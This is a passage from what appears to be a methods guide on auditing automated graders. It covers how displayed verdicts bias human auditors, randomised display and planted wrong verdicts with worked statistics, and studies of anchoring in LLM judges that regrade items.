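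The organiser should publish the full table of counts as well as kappa. Annotators in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* agreed 97.6% of the time on one category, but kappa was only 0.32 because almost every item deserved the same label. When one label is this common, chance agreement is very high, so a few disagreements are enough to make kappa low.

### Randomised display

The reveal in step 6 measures how much auditors revise a finished judgement, but not how they would have judged the item if they had seen the verdict from the start, when it might also have shortened their search. Measuring that requires the software to choose at random, for each item, whether to show the verdict from the start. The two groups of items should then be alike apart from the display, so any difference in the auditors' answers that is too large to be chance must come from the verdict.

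Suppose the organiser splits the batch's 400 passes into two groups, or arms, of 200. Auditors fault 12.5% of the solutions when the verdict is hidden and 6.8% when they can see "pass", a difference of 5.7 percentage points. If *p* is the fault rate and *n* the number of solutions in each arm, then

standard error = √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂].

The standard error is about 2.9 points. The difference is 1.94 times that, just short of the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.1 to 11.5 points. An organiser who used every pass in the batch could fail to confirm an effect that nearly halves the number of reported flaws. About 420 passes per arm would give an 80% chance of detecting it.

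The effect is easier to detect among the fails. With 50 fails in each arm, auditors would fault 76% when the verdict is hidden and 96% when they see "fail", a difference of 20 points with a standard error of 6.6. But the fails provide little evidence about false passes, so the organiser should analyse passes and fails separately.

The comparison is more precise if two auditors judge each solution, one with the verdict and one without, because both arms then contain the same solutions. For the batch's 400 passes, this would reduce the standard error to about 1.6 points. Using 800 different passes, each judged once, would give about 2.1. Each auditor should work in both arms, so that one strict auditor doesn't distort the comparison.

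If auditors work in both arms, any who gradually adopt the grader's standards would carry them over to the items where the verdict is hidden, and the experiment would understate the effect of showing it. The organiser could avoid this by assigning each auditor to only one arm, but would then need many auditors, because a difference between two small groups might just reflect who was in them.

Showing auditors the verdict on some items also leaves fewer items for estimating the grader's error rate, because only judgements made with the verdict hidden are independent of the grader. Splitting the passes equally between the two arms makes the standard error of that estimate about 1.4 times larger than if every verdict were hidden. An organiser who audits every week could run the comparison occasionally, or show the verdict on a small share of items each week and combine the results.

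Even the ideal auditor's fault rate would fall to 7.9%, so a fall doesn't prove that auditors rely too much on the automated verdict. To test for that, the organiser needs items with known labels.

### Planted wrong verdicts

A planted verdict is a wrong verdict that the organiser deliberately displays beside an item whose correct label is known. For example, the grader may have correctly failed a solution that crashes on an empty list, but the auditor's screen shows "pass". The organiser then compares how often auditors catch such flaws with and without the planted verdict. Showing "fail" beside sound solutions measures how often auditors wrongly reject them. Dratsch and colleagues tested radiologists with wrong suggestions in a similar way.

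This method needs far fewer items than randomised display alone, because every item is known to be flawed. An audit could show "pass" beside 20 flawed solutions and no verdict beside another 20. If the auditors behave as in the running example, they will catch 10 of the flawed solutions marked "pass" and 16 of those without a verdict. That difference of 30 percentage points is about 2.1 times its standard error, which is slightly clearer than the result from all 400 ordinary passes.

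But flaws that the grader caught may also be easier for people to catch, so auditors may catch a higher share of flaws after a planted "pass" than after a real false pass. Confirmed false passes from earlier audits are a better choice when the organiser has enough of them. The organiser can then show the grader's real verdict, because it was already wrong. These are still only the false passes that somebody found, and the ones nobody found may be harder to catch.

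Planting also makes the grader look worse than it is. Of the 200 passes in the displayed arm, 20 are already wrong. Adding 20 planted false passes would raise the share of wrong passes from 10% to 18%, and auditors who noticed would have good reason to trust the grader less. It is better to plant a few in each batch and combine the results over several months.

Auditors should know that the organiser has changed a few of the displayed verdicts to test the audit. If they discovered that the organiser had kept this secret, they might stop trusting the verdicts or the organiser. The instructions could disclose the changes without saying which verdicts are affected, and could add that the grader also makes mistakes. This notice may make auditors more careful than usual, but if every audit includes it, that extra care becomes normal practice. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, a general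 warning barely changed how often people followed the AI's mistakes while its answers were on screen, so the notice may not affect the measurement much.

After the audit, the organiser should tell auditors which verdicts were planted and show them their own results. These results are useful for training auditors but a poor basis for judging individuals, because an auditor who catches half of such flaws on average has a 6% chance of missing all of them in a set of four. The organiser must also keep planted verdicts out of the grader's error rate, the final labels and any training data.

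### When a second model regrades

A developer may ask a second model to regrade an item or settle a dispute, but an earlier score can anchor that model too. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 192,000 evaluations. Eight models scored 20 fixed texts, including summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers, from 0 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counted as acceptance. Each model scored each text 100 times at each of four randomness settings under three prompt conditions: no extra information, a note that the text was a revision, or a note with an attempt number and a prior score. The researchers drew the prior score at random from values below 4, so it carried no information about the text.

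With the prior score in the prompt, seven of the eight models gave lower scores on average. The fall ranged from 0.03 points for Llama-3.3-70B to 0.71 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose acceptance rate dropped by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1's scores fell by 0.41 and its acceptance rate by 14 points. Scores fell by about 0.05 points on average for code reviews and by around 0.3 for the other kinds of text. The experiment can't show how much of the fall came from the score itself, because the attempt number appeared with it.

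The models did not always behave as if they were averaging their own score with the earlier one. On one creative-writing task, GPT-4.1's mean score was 5.0 without a prior score and about 4.4 with one, and it was almost the same whether the prior score was 1.0 or 3.9. The model may have treated any low score as a sign that an earlier reviewer had rejected the text. On a summary, however, higher prior scores led to higher new ones. An organiser therefore can't assume a constant anchoring weight and subtract its effect.

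Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 on 441 real messages that people had sorted into three categories for compliance with a company's rules. An older classifier had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 22% of these mistakes when it couldn't see the old label, but only 11% when it could. On the other 219, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76% to 68% when they planted a wrong label.

They tried two remedies. In one, they told the model to assess each criterion step by step before deciding. In the other, they told it to ignore earlier scores and other metadata. The table shows how the earlier score or label changed the results under each instruction.

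| Instruction to GPT-4.1 | Change in score on one summary | Change in accuracy with a planted wrong label | Old mistakes corrected, label hidden | Old mistakes corrected, label shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.43 | −7.8 points | 22% | 11% |
| Assess step by step | −0.63 | −5.5 points | 37% | 23% |
| Ignore earlier verdicts | −0.46 | 0.0 points | 30% | 23% |

Telling the model to ignore earlier verdicts countered the effect of the planted labels, though the estimate is uncertain by about five points either way. It did not help with the summary, and the model still corrected fewer old mistakes when it could see the old label. Step-by-step assessment helped the model correct more mistakes, but it still did much better with the label hidden. Leaving out the earlier verdict therefore works better than either remedy. The models are old, so a developer should repeat the test on the grader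 in use.

Other information in the prompt can act as an anchor. *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used three model graders to score descriptions of animated triangles for how much intention they attributed to the shapes. The graders' prompt included the score expected from people, such as 4 to 5 out of 5. When the researchers removed it and regraded the same descriptions, the average fell from 2.46 to 2.31. If the anchor was the human average of 4.3, that is an anchoring weight of only about 0.08. But the study was meant to compare the models with those same people, so even a small pull made the comparison partly circular.

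*Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) reports a related problem in LLM graders that score whether two database entries describe the same thing. When the prompt revealed the correct label, the graders' scores for matching pairs had a correlation of only 0.23 to 0.41 with human scores, compared with 0.78 to 0.87 for non-matching pairs. The paper attributes this to anchoring, but a simpler possible explanation is that the human scores for matching pairs varied little, since they averaged 9.8, close to full marks.

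A model that regrades an item should start in a fresh conversation that contains only the item, the rubric and the source material. If it has to settle a dispute, it can first record its own verdict there, then see the two conflicting opinions in random order in a separate call. Earlier scores can easily slip into a prompt through a template or a saved conversation, so the organiser should store both the exact text sent to the model and its answer.
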